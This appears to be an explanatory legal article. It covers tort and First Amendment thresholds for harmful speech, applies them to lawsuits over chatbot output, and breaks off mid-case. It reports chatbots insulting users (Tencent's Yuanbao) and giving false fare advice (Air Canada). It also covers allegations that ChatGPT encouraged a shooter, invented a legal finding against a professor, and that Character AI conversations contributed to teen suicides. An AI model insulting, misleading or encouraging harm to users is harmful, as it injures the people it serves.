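# Legal thresholds for harmful speech and how they apply to conversational AI

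## What must a court decide when words are said to have caused harm?

Most speech that hurts people is lawful. Someone who wants compensation for harm caused by another's words usually has to prove a tort, which is a civil wrong other than breach of contract. Every tort has elements, the things a claimant must prove, and lawyers call a claim actionable when it meets all of them. Since 2023, people have brought tort claims over the output of conversational AI systems, or chatbots, which use a large language model to converse with users. Some of the suits follow a suicide or a shooting, while others concern false accusations or bad advice. Most are in American courts, and English, German and EU law set some of the legal thresholds differently.

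In January 2026 a user of Yuanbao, a chatbot from the Chinese company Tencent, complained that it had answered requests for help with computer code with "Get lost" and had called one request "dumb". According to The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026), Tencent apologised, blamed a rare fault in the model's output and found no sign in its logs that a human had typed the replies. Nobody reported a loss from these insults, but a polite, inaccurate reply from another chatbot led to an award of damages in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, and it replied that a traveller could claim the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, but Air Canada did not give such reductions after travel. The tribunal,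 which hears small claims in British Columbia, ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

The idea behind that line is older than any of the cases. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce a person only to prevent harm to others, not because others find the conduct distasteful or for the person's own good, though he made an exception for children. The philosopher Joel Feinberg treated offense separately in *Offense to Others* (1985). He defined harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests, such as health, property or reputation, and offense as a disagreeable state of mind (disgust, shame, annoyance) that mostly passes and leaves those interests intact. He thought serious offense could sometimes justify a criminal ban, but only after weighing how intense and how avoidable it is against the value of the offending conduct. Neither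 philosopher was writing rules for tort suits, and their ideas fit tort law only loosely, since courts do compensate some purely mental suffering.

### The four elements of negligence

Negligence is causing injury by failing to take the care a reasonable person or firm would take. To win, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the damage is of a kind the law compensates. The usual civil standard of proof is "more likely than not", which is far lower than the criminal standard.

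Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which resembles ordinary negligence except that the careless act is a misleading statement and the causal link is the listener's reasonable reliance on it. The case shows the elements in their simplest form. The Civil Resolution Tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because of their commercial relationship as service provider and customer, and breached it by not taking reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline argued that the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct rule, but it could not explain why a customer should trust one part of its website over another. On causation, the tribunal accepted that Moffatt had relied on the answer and would not otherwise have flown at the last minute at full fare. The damage was the difference between the full fares and the bereavement fares.

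The Yuanbao user's negligence claim would have failed on the fourth element. Courts are wary of negligence claims for distress alone, and a moment's annoyance is far less than they require.

Duty and causation are much harder to establish when the injury is physical and a human decision comes between the words and the injury. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure a given person or class of persons, and American courts do not ordinarily impose one to protect strangers from someone else's crime. To prove causation, the claimant must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the breach was a proximate cause, meaning one close enough to the injury for the law to attach responsibility to it. Duty and causation both depend heavily on whether the injury was foreseeable. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's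 Crimes* describes a suit in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI responds that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting. Either argument can defeat the claim even if every quoted message is genuine.

### How a chatbot's words come about

Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. The Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website. A court needs a person or company whose conduct it can judge, so it matters who did what before the words appeared.

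*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) explains that a language model predicts what should come next from the prompt and the words it has already produced, rather than looking up a stored answer, so it can generate statements that appear nowhere in its training data. Mark Lemley is a law professor who has written about trade secrets. An early version of ChatGPT generated the false claim that a court had found him liable for misappropriating trade secrets, most likely because his name was statistically associated with the topic.

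The company that trains a model is its developer, and the company that offers it to users in a product is its deployer. OpenAI fills both roles for ChatGPT, while a bank or an airline typically deploys a model that another firm developed.

| Step | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's internal numbers change until it predicts text well across a vast collection of writing | The developer, which selects the text, though other people wrote it |
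| Fine-tuning | Further training on chosen examples and on ratings of answers makes some kinds of reply likelier and others rarer | The developer, and sometimes a deployer that adapts the model |
| Deployer's instructions | A standing text ahead of each conversation sets the chatbot's role, tone and limits | The deployer |
| Prompts | The user's messages join the earlier conversation as the text for the model to continue | The user |
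| Sampling | Software draws each next word, partly at random, from the words the model rates as probable | The developer or deployer sets the amount of randomness; nobody picks the word |

Because of that last step, the same question can get different answers on different days, and an unlikely answer will eventually appear. Tencent gave this kind of explanation for the insults, and TechNode's *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (2026) reported that several users had posted examples. Suppose a harmful reply has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing each time. Over ten million independent replies, the expected number is ten, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, or more than 99.99%. Tens of millions of people use Yuanbao every day. A company in that position can foresee that some user will get the bad reply, but not which one.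 A negligence case may depend on which of those two facts the judge considers relevant.

### The scale of fault

No employee wrote the sentence that misled Moffatt, and probably nobody at the airline saw it before Moffatt did. Any fault must therefore lie in how people designed, tested and released the system, or in what they did or failed to do after learning of a problem.

The law distinguishes between degrees of fault. For example, a chatbot might tell a user that two medicines are safe together when they are not. If the company wanted users to fall ill, or knew that they were practically certain to, it acted with intent. If its staff had seen the error repeatedly in tests and released the product anyway, that looks like recklessness, the conscious disregard of a substantial risk. If nobody knew, but a reasonable firm would have run the tests and found out, the company was negligent. If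 it tested with all reasonable care and still missed the error, it owes nothing unless the rule is strict liability, which is liability without proof of fault. American product law comes closest to strict liability, although claims over a design defect (a flaw that makes a product unreasonably dangerous even when made as intended) often still require a court to consider reasonableness.

Different torts require different degrees of fault. A claim for careless injury requires only negligence. Intentional infliction of emotional distress requires intent or recklessness. A public official suing for defamation must prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The higher the degree of fault required, the better the evidence a claimant needs of what particular people knew, and claimants can rarely get that evidence without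 the company's internal documents.

The claimant must also show that particular people knew the statement was false. In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), a newspaper had printed false statements that articles in its own archive contradicted. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the archive did not show that the paper "knew" the statements were false. The claimant had to prove that the staff responsible for publishing them knew. By the same reasoning, finding the truth somewhere in a model's training data would not show that anyone at the developer knew an answer was false.

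### Why the First Amendment reaches private lawsuits

The First Amendment begins "Congress shall make no law", and the Fourteenth extends its limits to the states, so neither seems at first to apply when one private party sues another. Alabama's highest court took that view when L. B. Sullivan, a Montgomery city commissioner, won $500,000 from the *New York Times* and four clergymen over an advertisement supporting Martin Luther King. The advertisement had several facts wrong, including the number of times King had been arrested, which it gave as seven instead of four. The court reasoned that the Fourteenth Amendment is directed against state action, not private action.

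The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. Sullivan sued as a private litigant, but Alabama's courts applied Alabama's rule to award him money, and a damages award is an exercise of state power whether the rule comes from a statute or from judges. The justices also noted that Sullivan's award was a thousand times the largest fine under Alabama's criminal libel statute, and that a defendant in a civil case has neither the criminal standard of proof nor any protection against being sued again over the same words. Another claimant had already won a second $500,000 award over the same advertisement, and three more suits sought a total of $2 million. Fear of such awards can deter speech more effectively than fear of prosecution. It deters true statements as well as false ones, because speakers who doubt they can prove the truth in court will avoid making them.

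A claimant can prove every element of a tort and still lose because the speech is protected. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), a jury had awarded a dead Marine's father $10.9 million against a church that picketed his son's funeral with hateful signs. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the signs addressed public issues and that the jury's finding of outrageousness could not remove their protection. It also observed that protection is often weaker for speech on purely private matters, such as a credit report sent to five subscribers. Many chatbot conversations are about one user's private troubles and reach only that user. If chatbot output counts as protected speech at all, this may help claimants.

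The principle restrains courts and legislatures. If a company trains its chatbot to refuse certain subjects, a user who dislikes the refusals has no First Amendment claim against the company, because it is not the state.

### What each stage of a case proves

A lawsuit opens with a complaint, in which the claimant sets out allegations. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted eight new complaints from state attorneys general and five from private claimants in one week of October 2026. The count is a good measure of how much litigation there is, but it does not show whether the allegations are true. The state complaints also do not represent eight independent investigations, since the states share lawyers and long passages are identical.

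Defendants usually respond with a motion to dismiss (called a demurrer in California's state courts), which asks the judge to end the case at the start because the alleged facts, even if true, support no claim. The judge assumes the facts are true only to decide the motion, so a refusal settles none of them. The best-known chatbot ruling is a partial refusal. Megan Garcia alleges that conversations on Character AI, an app for talking with invented characters, played a part in the suicide of Garcia's 14-year-old son. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Orlando, refused in part to dismiss the suit and let claims in negligence and product liability go forward. Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, points out that such a decision finds neither that the allegations are true nor that the claims will succeed. The same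 is true of the July 2026 ruling that Google must defend a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false AI-generated statements, reported in Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A judge who grants the motion on the substance of a claim does decide a question of law, because the ruling means that, in that judge's view, the alleged facts would not be enough even if the claimant proved them all.

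If the court lets the case proceed, the parties exchange documents and question witnesses under oath, and the claimant may get to see the company's test results and internal warnings. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a decision without trial on the ground that no material fact is in dispute. Any remaining claims go to trial, where a jury or judge decides what happened, and the loser can appeal.

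In the funeral case, the father brought five claims against the church. The trial judge gave the church summary judgment on two of them, defamation and publicity given to private life, and the jury found for the father on the other three. The judge then cut the award to $5 million, an appeals court threw it out entirely, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court. Appeals are unusually important in speech cases because the higher court examines the whole record itself instead of simply deferring to the jury. Appellate rulings also bind lower courts, whereas other judges don't have to follow a trial judge's ruling like the one in Garcia's case, though they may find it persuasive.

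Many cases settle before a court decides these questions. In January 2026, the parties in *Montoya v. Character Technologies*, a Colorado family's suit over a daughter's suicide, told the court that they had agreed in principle to resolve it, as Rinkerman notes. A settlement is a contract that binds the people who sign it, but it sets no precedent because no court has ruled on the facts or the law. It is also weak evidence of fault, since a company may pay because it expects to lose or because a trial would cost more than the settlement and make its internal messages public.

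## Where does the law separate offense from actionable harm?

Few chatbot suits have produced rulings that bind other courts, so the thresholds still come from cases between people. Some are torts, while others only define speech that the First Amendment does not protect and give nobody a claim. For example, showing that a speech was incitement only removes the speaker's constitutional defense. A plaintiff seeking damages must still prove a tort, and a prosecutor must still prove a crime.

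### Intentional infliction of emotional distress

Most American courts take the tort of intentional infliction of emotional distress from the *Restatement of Torts*, in which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, sets out the rules it finds in decided cases. Under section 46 of the second edition (1965), people are liable if they intentionally or recklessly cause someone severe emotional distress by extreme and outrageous conduct, even if the claimant suffers no bodily harm. In the standard account, the claim became respectable only when the Institute adopted section 46 in 1948, but Rabin (2009), in *Emotional Distress in Tort Law*, argues that its origins are much older.

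*Harris v. Jones* (1977), decided by the Court of Appeals of Maryland, illustrates how the elements work. William Harris, who stuttered, worked at a General Motors assembly plant. Over five months in 1975, a supervisor named Jones mimicked Harris's stutter more than 30 times and told him two or three times a week not to get nervous. A jury awarded $3,500 in compensatory and $15,000 in punitive damages against both Jones and the company.

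The judges adopted four elements: the conduct must be intentional or reckless, it must be extreme and outrageous, it must cause the distress, and the distress must be severe. They had no doubt that Jones acted intentionally, but Harris lost because they found no evidence of a severely disabling emotional response. Harris had felt "shaken up" and had seen a doctor once in those months, but the doctor prescribed pills for nerves, the same treatment he had received for six years before the mockery began. The court therefore did not decide whether mocking a man's disability 30 times is outrageous.

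The official comments to section 46 of the Restatement define recklessness as deliberate disregard of a high probability that severe distress will follow. They define outrageous conduct as conduct that goes beyond all possible bounds of decency. Comment d excludes "mere insults, indignities, threats, annoyances, petty oppressions, or other trivialities", on the view that people have to put up with a certain amount of rough language and unkindness. A judge first decides whether anyone could reasonably call the conduct outrageous, and the jury decides whether it was only if reasonable people could differ.

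Judges require conduct to be very outrageous. The Maryland court described a Colorado case in which a supervisor told a paraplegic employee in a letter of reprimand that the job existed only because of the employee's handicap, which was not outrageous enough. In a successful Virginia case, *Womack v. Eldridge* (1974), an investigator used deceit to get a man's photograph so that a defense lawyer could show it to child victims of sexual abuse, hoping they would identify him as the abuser. The man had nothing to do with the crimes, but the police questioned him and he had to appear repeatedly as a witness. In a later opinion, a Maryland court again excluded mere insults and told judges to use the tort sparingly.

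Under comment f, conduct that would not otherwise be outrageous may become so if the speaker knows that a physical or mental condition makes the listener unusually susceptible to distress. A lawyers' handbook chapter, *Section 10 Defendant's Knowledge of Plaintiff's Particular Susceptibilities to Emotional Distress* (2012), gives the example of *LaBrier v. Anheuser Ford* (1981). A car dealer's employees questioned a woman for 25 minutes in a loud and threatening voice, in front of her neighbors, and threatened to have her husband arrested. They knew she had a history of severe emotional problems, and a Missouri appeals court held that a jury could find their conduct outrageous.

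The law also ignores exaggerated and unreasonable distress unless it comes from a susceptibility that the speaker knew about. In cases discussed by O'Brien, who writes about highly sensitive people, courts otherwise measure distress by the reactions of a person of ordinary sensibilities. O'Brien objects that this standard hardly fits people who feel things more strongly than most. In one of these cases, *Slocum v. Food Fair Stores* (1958), a Florida shopper asked an employee the price of an item and was told "you stink to me". The shopper, who had heart disease, alleged that a heart attack followed. The claim failed because the employee had no special knowledge of the shopper's condition and the remark would not have caused an ordinary person severe distress.

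It also matters whether the speaker abused a position of authority over the listener (comment e). In *Alcorn v. Anbro Engineering* (1970), an employer humiliated a Black employee with a racial slur and fired him without cause. California's highest court allowed the claim and held that an employee deserves more protection from insult than a stranger does. Under comment f, however, the tort still requires "major outrage" in all these cases.

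### Constitutional limits on claims for distress

Even outrageous cruelty can be lawful when it is part of public debate. In 1983 *Hustler* magazine printed a parody advertisement in which the minister Jerry Falwell appeared to describe a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. Small print called it a parody "not to be taken seriously". The jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because nobody could reasonably have understood the parody as fact, but it awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress.

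The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the award in *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988). It held that public figures and officials cannot recover for distress over a publication like the *Hustler* parody unless it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice, the fault standard from *New York Times v. Sullivan*. Falwell had argued that intent to wound was the essence of the tort and that truth or falsity should not matter. The justices agreed that the law has little sympathy for such intent, but they thought that punishing it would expose political cartoonists to damages. They saw a difference between the parody and Thomas Nast's nineteenth-century cartoons of the corrupt New York politician "Boss" Tweed, but doubted that any principled standard could separate them. They were sure that "outrageous" was not such a standard, because jurors would apply it according to their own tastes.

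*Snyder v. Phelps* (2011) extended this reasoning to a claimant who was not a public figure, a father who sued over picketing near his son's funeral. Whether speech concerns a public matter depends on its content, form and context. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that the picketers stood on public land about 1,000 feet from the church and followed police instructions. The father's distress came from what the signs said, and people standing on the same spot with signs reading "God Loves You" would have faced no claim.

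The ruling leaves much unresolved. A few weeks after the funeral, one picketer had posted a denunciation of the Snyder family on the church's website. The Court did not consider the post because the father's petition did not mention it, and added that an internet posting may raise distinct issues. Justice Breyer joined the majority but did not read the decision as leaving states powerless if someone revealed the most intimate details of a private person's life to publicize a political view. The free-speech group FIRE has pointed out that because the opinion relies so heavily on the value of public discourse, it does not make clear how far the First Amendment protects private speech. For a cruel message that only one person reads, the best guide is still the Court's remark that speech on purely private matters often receives weaker protection.

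### Negligent infliction of emotional distress

Carelessness is enough for this tort only in a few settings. American courts once required some physical contact, a requirement that Rabin says ended around 1960. Many states now let people recover damages if the defendant carelessly put them in physical danger or if they saw a close relative suffer an injury. Some also allow recovery for a near miss that caused severe fright, and some recognize a claim between parties with a contract or a similar relationship, according to *Rethinking Intentional Infliction of Emotional Distress*. The distress must be serious, and some states also require physical symptoms.

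Few of these claims arise from words alone, but *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980) did. Doctors wrongly told a woman that she had syphilis and instructed her to tell her husband so he could be tested. He was not infected, but suspicion between the couple ended the marriage. California's highest court let the husband sue for his distress without any physical injury because the doctors could easily have foreseen how their mistake would affect him. California judges have since read the decision narrowly, as depending on a duty the doctors had taken on toward the husband, and speakers owe the public no general duty to take care with its feelings.

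### Speech that loses constitutional protection

The Supreme Court has identified a few categories of speech that the First Amendment does not protect, or protects much less. Five of them bear on harmful speech between individuals, and they differ in the mental state they require of the speaker.

**Incitement.** Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Ohio, invited a television reporter to film a rally at a farm. The film showed 12 hooded figures, some armed, burning a cross. Only the participants and the news crew were present. Brandenburg said "revengeance" was possible if the government continued to suppress white people. An Ohio court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison for advocating violence as a means of political reform.

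In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed Brandenburg's conviction and held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker directs it "to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and it is likely to have that effect. An annotated edition of *Brandenburg v. Ohio* attributes the result to Brandenburg's conditional wording, since he said only that revenge "might have to be taken". The Court applied the imminence requirement strictly in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), where a protester shouted that the crowd would take the street "later" or "again" as police cleared him off the road. The state could not punish this speech because it was at most a call for illegal action at some indefinite future time. Speech can be incitement even if no violence follows, but the speaker must intend violence, and it must be both likely and imminent.

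A **true threat** is a serious statement that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence. The speaker need not plan to carry it out, because the fear it causes is itself an injury. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages over two years to a singer who never answered and repeatedly blocked him. Some suggested that he was watching her, and one told her to die. Colorado prosecuted him under a stalking law that followed a campaign by a woman whose sister was killed by a stalker (Smolla, 2023). The prosecution had to show only that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening.

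In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a purely objective test for threats was not enough and required recklessness. Under this standard, the speaker must be aware that others could regard the words as threatening violence and deliver them anyway, according to LegiSource's *U.S. Supreme Court Extends First Amendment Rights While Limiting Colorado Law on Stalking* (2024). SCOTUSblog reported Justice Kagan's reasoning that a purely objective test would also silence people who meant no threat but feared being misunderstood. According to Popehat's *Supreme Court Clarifies "True Threats" First Amendment Exception*, seven of the nine justices wanted some proof of the speaker's state of mind, and five endorsed recklessness as the general rule. The majority did not require intent, as the law does for incitement, because incitement is much closer to ordinary political argument,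 whereas requiring intent for threats would protect little of value.

**Fighting words.** In *Chaplinsky v. New Hampshire* (1942), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a Jehovah's Witness who had called a city marshal a "racketeer" and a "Fascist" to his face. It defined fighting words as those that "by their very utterance inflict injury" or tend to provoke an immediate breach of the peace. Later decisions have largely abandoned the first half of that definition, which would cover a great deal of cruel speech. They now confine the category to personal insults, said directly to someone, that are inherently likely to provoke a violent reaction. The Court has not upheld a conviction on this ground since 1942, and it has never settled what mental state the speaker must have. The rule is a poor fit for messages sent from hundreds of miles away, because the recipient can't immediately attack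 the sender.

**Fraud.** In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), professional fundraisers allegedly told donors that most of their money would help Vietnam veterans while keeping 85 cents of every dollar. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the First Amendment did not bar the state's fraud suit. Under Illinois law, the state had to prove that the fundraisers knowingly made a false statement of material fact (one that matters to the donor's decision), that they intended to mislead donors, and that they succeeded. A private claimant must normally also show a loss from relying on the lie. Falsity alone does not remove protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court struck down a federal law that punished lies about military medals whether or not anyone lost anything by them. Prosecutors had used it to charge a local official who falsely claimed to hold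 the Medal of Honor.

**Speech integral to a crime.** The First Amendment does not protect speech that carries out another crime, such as blackmail or an agreement to fix prices. The category goes back to *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), in which a union of ice peddlers picketed a company to make it stop selling ice to non-members. Such an agreement would have broken Missouri's law against restraints of trade, so the state's courts could order the picketing to stop. The underlying crime determines what mental state and harm are required. That crime must be separate from the speech itself, or a legislature could remove protection from any speech by banning it. This requirement matters in prosecutions for encouraging suicide, where the listener's act is usually not a crime.

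### The English tort of intentional harm

A similar tort in English law came from a case about a practical joke. In *Wilkinson v Downton* (1897), a customer at a London pub falsely told the landlord's wife that her husband had broken his legs in an accident and wanted her help to get home. The shock made her vomit and left her ill for weeks, and the jury assessed the damages for the illness at £100.

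Fraud law could not easily support that sum. It covered the 1 shilling and 10½ pence she spent sending people to fetch her husband, because she spent the money in reliance on the lie, but her illness came from the shock of hearing it. Mr Justice Wright instead allowed the sum because the defendant had wilfully done something likely to cause physical harm. The judge attributed to him an intention to cause that harm, although the defendant had meant only to amuse the pub's other customers.

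The UK Supreme Court's *James Rhodes v OPO* (2015) restated and narrowed the tort. The pianist James Rhodes had written a memoir that described, in brutal language, years of rape in childhood. His former wife sued on behalf of their son, then about 11, who had Asperger's syndrome and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. A psychologist who had interviewed the boy thought reading the material was likely to cause him severe distress and psychological harm. The Court of Appeal temporarily barred Rhodes from publishing "graphic" accounts of the abuse. The Supreme Court unanimously lifted the ban.

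Lady Hale and Lord Toulson, who wrote the main judgment, set out three elements. The defendant must direct words or conduct at the claimant without justification or reasonable excuse. The defendant must intend to cause physical harm or severe mental or emotional distress. The claimant must suffer physical harm or a recognised psychiatric illness. Rhodes had written for the public at large, he had every justification for telling his own story, and nothing suggested that he wanted to hurt his son.

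The judges abolished the old rule that attributed intention to the defendant as a matter of law. A court may still infer from the facts that someone intended the distress, and Lord Neuberger thought the joker in the 1897 case could hardly have denied intending it. The judges also rejected recklessness as a basis for liability. They thought liability would be disproportionate if, for example, one neighbour insulted another during a quarrel, meaning to upset but not to cause severe distress, and the other became mentally ill. A hostage-taker who terrifies a family to get a ransom, however, would be liable for a resulting psychiatric illness even without having thought about that risk, because causing severe distress was the means of getting the money.

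English law therefore requires more than section 46 on both intent and injury. An American claimant can win by proving recklessness and severe distress, without a diagnosis. But English law does not separately require outrageousness, although Lord Neuberger saw some merit in such a requirement. He also saw a powerful case for compensating significant distress without psychiatric illness, and that point remains open. It is also unsettled whether words that are abusive, but neither deceptive nor threatening, can ever be enough. For repeated cruelty, the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 allows damages for a course of conduct but not for a single remark.

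### The thresholds compared

| Threshold | Test | Mental state | Harm required | Decided case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Extreme and outrageous conduct, beyond mere insult | Intent or recklessness | Severe distress | *Harris v. Jones*: claim failed because the distress was not severe |
| The same tort, when a public figure sues over a publication | As above, plus a false statement of fact | As above, plus actual malice about the falsehood | Severe distress | *Hustler v. Falwell*: award reversed |
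| Negligent infliction of emotional distress | Breach of a duty that extends to distress | Carelessness | Serious distress, in some states with physical symptoms | *Molien v. Kaiser*: claim allowed |
| Incitement | Advocacy directed to imminent lawless action and likely to produce it | Intent | None need occur, but lawless action must be likely and imminent | *Brandenburg v. Ohio*: conviction reversed |
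| True threat | Serious statement that the speaker will commit unlawful violence | Recklessness about how others will take it | Fear of violence; no attack need follow | *Counterman v. Colorado*: judgment set aside |
| Fighting words | Direct personal insult likely to provoke violence at once | Not settled | Likely immediate violence | *Chaplinsky v. New Hampshire*: conviction upheld |
| Fraud | False statement of material fact that misleads the listener | Knowledge of falsity and intent to mislead | For a private claimant, loss from relying on it | *Telemarketing Associates*: suit allowed |
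| Speech integral to a crime | Words that carry out a separate crime | Whatever that crime requires | Whatever that crime requires | *Giboney v. Empire Storage*: order against picketing upheld |
| Intentional harm in English law | Unjustified words or conduct directed at the claimant | Intent to cause physical harm or severe distress | Physical harm or recognised psychiatric illness | *Rhodes v OPO*: claim failed |
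| Defamation | False statement about the claimant, made to someone else, that damages reputation | – | – | – |

The same few facts often decide these cases, though no test uses all of them. Falsity, for example, is essential to fraud and defamation but irrelevant to threats. Section 46, on intentional infliction of emotional distress, does not mention it, but falsity is decisive when a public figure sues over a parody. In England, the main judgment in *Rhodes* found it hard to imagine liability in the comparable tort for speech that is not deceptive, threatening or possibly abusive.

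Intent matters most where the harm depends on somebody else's decision or consists only of feelings. Carelessness can be enough for liability when a doctor gives a patient the wrong diagnosis, but incitement requires intent because the listener has to choose to break the law. Incitement also requires imminence, because an audience with time to think can also hear the other side. The torts of distress don't require imminence, and the passage of time can help the claimant, since long-lasting distress is better evidence of severity.

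Targeting and known vulnerability usually go together. Someone who addresses one person can learn what that person can bear, while an author or a picketer cannot adjust to every member of the audience. If the law judged speech by its effect on the most fragile possible reader, as the Court of Appeal came close to allowing in *Rhodes*, hardly any frank book about abuse would be safe to publish. The last requirement is severity, and a claim can fail on it even when, as in *Harris*, the cruelty was deliberate, repeated and aimed at a known disability.

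### One sentence from four speakers

Suppose someone says "Nobody would miss you." In all four of the following situations, the only realistic claims are for emotional distress. The remark is not a threat, because the speaker doesn't say they will commit violence, and it is not incitement, because they don't urge anyone to break the law. It is not fraud, because they don't trick anyone out of anything, and it is not defamation, because they don't tell third parties anything that would damage a reputation.

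*A stranger posts it under someone's photograph.* Comment d excludes this kind of insult, even if the reader takes it very badly, because the stranger knows nothing about the reader. An English court would probably treat it like the quarrel between neighbours, since the stranger may have wanted to upset the reader but not to cause severe distress. Hundreds of such posts over months, after the reader had blocked the stranger, could amount to statutory harassment or stalking.

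*A manager says it to an employee.* The manager's authority counts in the employee's favor, as it did in *Alcorn*. One remark is still unlikely to be outrageous, and repeated remarks might not be enough either. The claim might fail, as Harris's did, unless the employee could show lasting and disabling effects, for instance through medical records. In *Wainwright v Home Office* (2003), the English judge Lord Hoffmann said that people in workplaces all over the country say things intended to humiliate one another, and doubted that litigation was always the right answer.

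*A singer puts it in a song.* The song reaches thousands of people but is not aimed at any of them. A depressed listener may take the line personally, but the singer does not know that listener exists. A claim under the English tort fails because the singer did not direct the words at the claimant, and an American court would also have to consider the song's protection as artistic expression. A song that named a former partner and disclosed details of a private illness would be a harder case, close to the one that worried Justice Breyer.

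*Someone sends it in private messages to a person they know is depressed.* The sentence comes closest to being actionable here. The sender has chosen the listener and knows about the condition, so comment f applies, and the privacy of the exchange weakens the First Amendment defense. An American claimant could succeed by proving that the sender deliberately disregarded a high probability of severe distress and that such distress followed. In England, the claimant would have to prove that the sender actually intended severe distress and that a recognised psychiatric illness followed. The English court would still have to decide whether abuse without deception or threats is enough. Even in America, a single message might fall short of "major outrage", but if the sender continued for weeks after hearing that the messages were making the illness worse, a judge would probably let a jury decide.

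## When have speakers been held liable for a listener's suicide or violence?

If the depressed person who received those messages had died by suicide, the family could sue for wrongful death, a claim that relatives bring when a tort kills someone. Carelessness can be enough for that claim, without proof of outrageous conduct. But the sender would argue that the dead person made the final decision. The listener's own decision raises the same difficulty when the listener attacks someone else.

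American families have brought such claims over songs, films, games, a radio contest and a manual for contract killers. Speakers who addressed the public have nearly always won, while those who tried to influence one person they knew to be suicidal have fared worse. However, the leading decisions about that second group come from criminal prosecutions.

### Suicide as an intervening cause

Charles Scheffer, a railroad passenger, was injured in a collision and killed himself eight months later. His executors claimed that the injuries had driven him insane. In the 1880s the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them, because his own act was the proximate cause of his death and nobody would have expected a train accident to lead to suicide.

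Most American courts came to treat a suicide as a superseding cause, meaning a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of responsibility. A family could therefore lose even if it proved that the person would have lived without the defendant's wrongdoing.

Courts have since made exceptions. Under section 455 of the second *Restatement of Torts*, a negligent defendant is responsible for a suicide if the injury left the person too disturbed to understand the act or resist the impulse. Under *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal, defendants who set out to cause serious mental distress can be liable even if the person was sane, as long as their conduct was a substantial factor in the suicide. Hospitals and jails can't rely on the rule when they carelessly fail to watch someone they know to be suicidal, because they had a duty to prevent the suicide. Missouri's highest court went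 further in *Kivland v. Columbia Orthopaedic Group* (2011), about a man who killed himself after surgery left him in severe pain. It dropped the insanity requirement and asked whether the suicide was a natural and probable result of the negligence.

The rule for violence is similar. Someone else's crime usually breaks the chain of causation unless the defendant should have foreseen it. The Sixth Circuit's *James v. Meow Media, Inc.* (2002), a federal appeals decision about a school shooting, gives two examples from Kentucky. A defendant who piled trash against a building could not avoid liability just because an arsonist lit it. A bar that keeps serving a drunk customer should foresee that the customer might crash a car, but not that the customer might shoot someone.

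Most of the older media cases ended before courts considered causation, because judges found no duty of care or held that the First Amendment protected the speech. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, expects causation to decide the negligence claims over ChatGPT. California courts now test causation by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm.

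### Speech to the public

In September 1974 NBC broadcast *Born Innocent*, a film about a girl in a state-run home who is sexually assaulted by four other girls. Four days later, minors who had watched and discussed the scene allegedly attacked a nine-year-old girl in a similar way on a San Francisco beach. Her lawyers offered to show that NBC knew of research on violence among children and had broadcast the film without a proper warning. They told the jury that they would not try to prove incitement, and the trial judge then ended the case.

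The California Court of Appeal agreed in *Olivia N. v. National Broadcasting Co.* (1981). The judges thought that if carelessness were enough for liability, networks would avoid controversial subjects and adults might be left with only programs fit for children. The girl's lawyers suggested a separate rule for fiction, but the judges replied that a child can imitate a news report too. They held that a claimant in the girl's position must prove incitement under the *Brandenburg* test.

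The evidence of causation was much stronger in *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine, Inc.* (1987), a federal appeal decided by the Fifth Circuit. A 14-year-old boy had died attempting a sexual practice described in *Hustler*. A jury found that the article had incited him and awarded a total of $182,000 to his mother and the friend who discovered his body. The appeals judges accepted that he had read the article immediately beforehand and that no psychological abnormality explained his reaction. But they reversed the verdict because the article had warned readers at least ten times that the practice was dangerous and could not fairly be read as advocacy. They also refused to allow liability for negligence, which they thought would just as easily threaten an article about hang-gliding. One of the judges, Edith Jones, agreed with the result only because the mother had not appealed the earlier dismissal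 of her negligence claims.

The best-known suicide case involved the singer Ozzy Osbourne. John McCollum, who was 19 and had serious emotional problems, killed himself in 1984 after listening to Osbourne's records for hours. His parents claimed that Osbourne and his record company had aimed the music at troubled young people. They argued that Osbourne had created a special relationship with his fans by habitually addressing the listener as "you".

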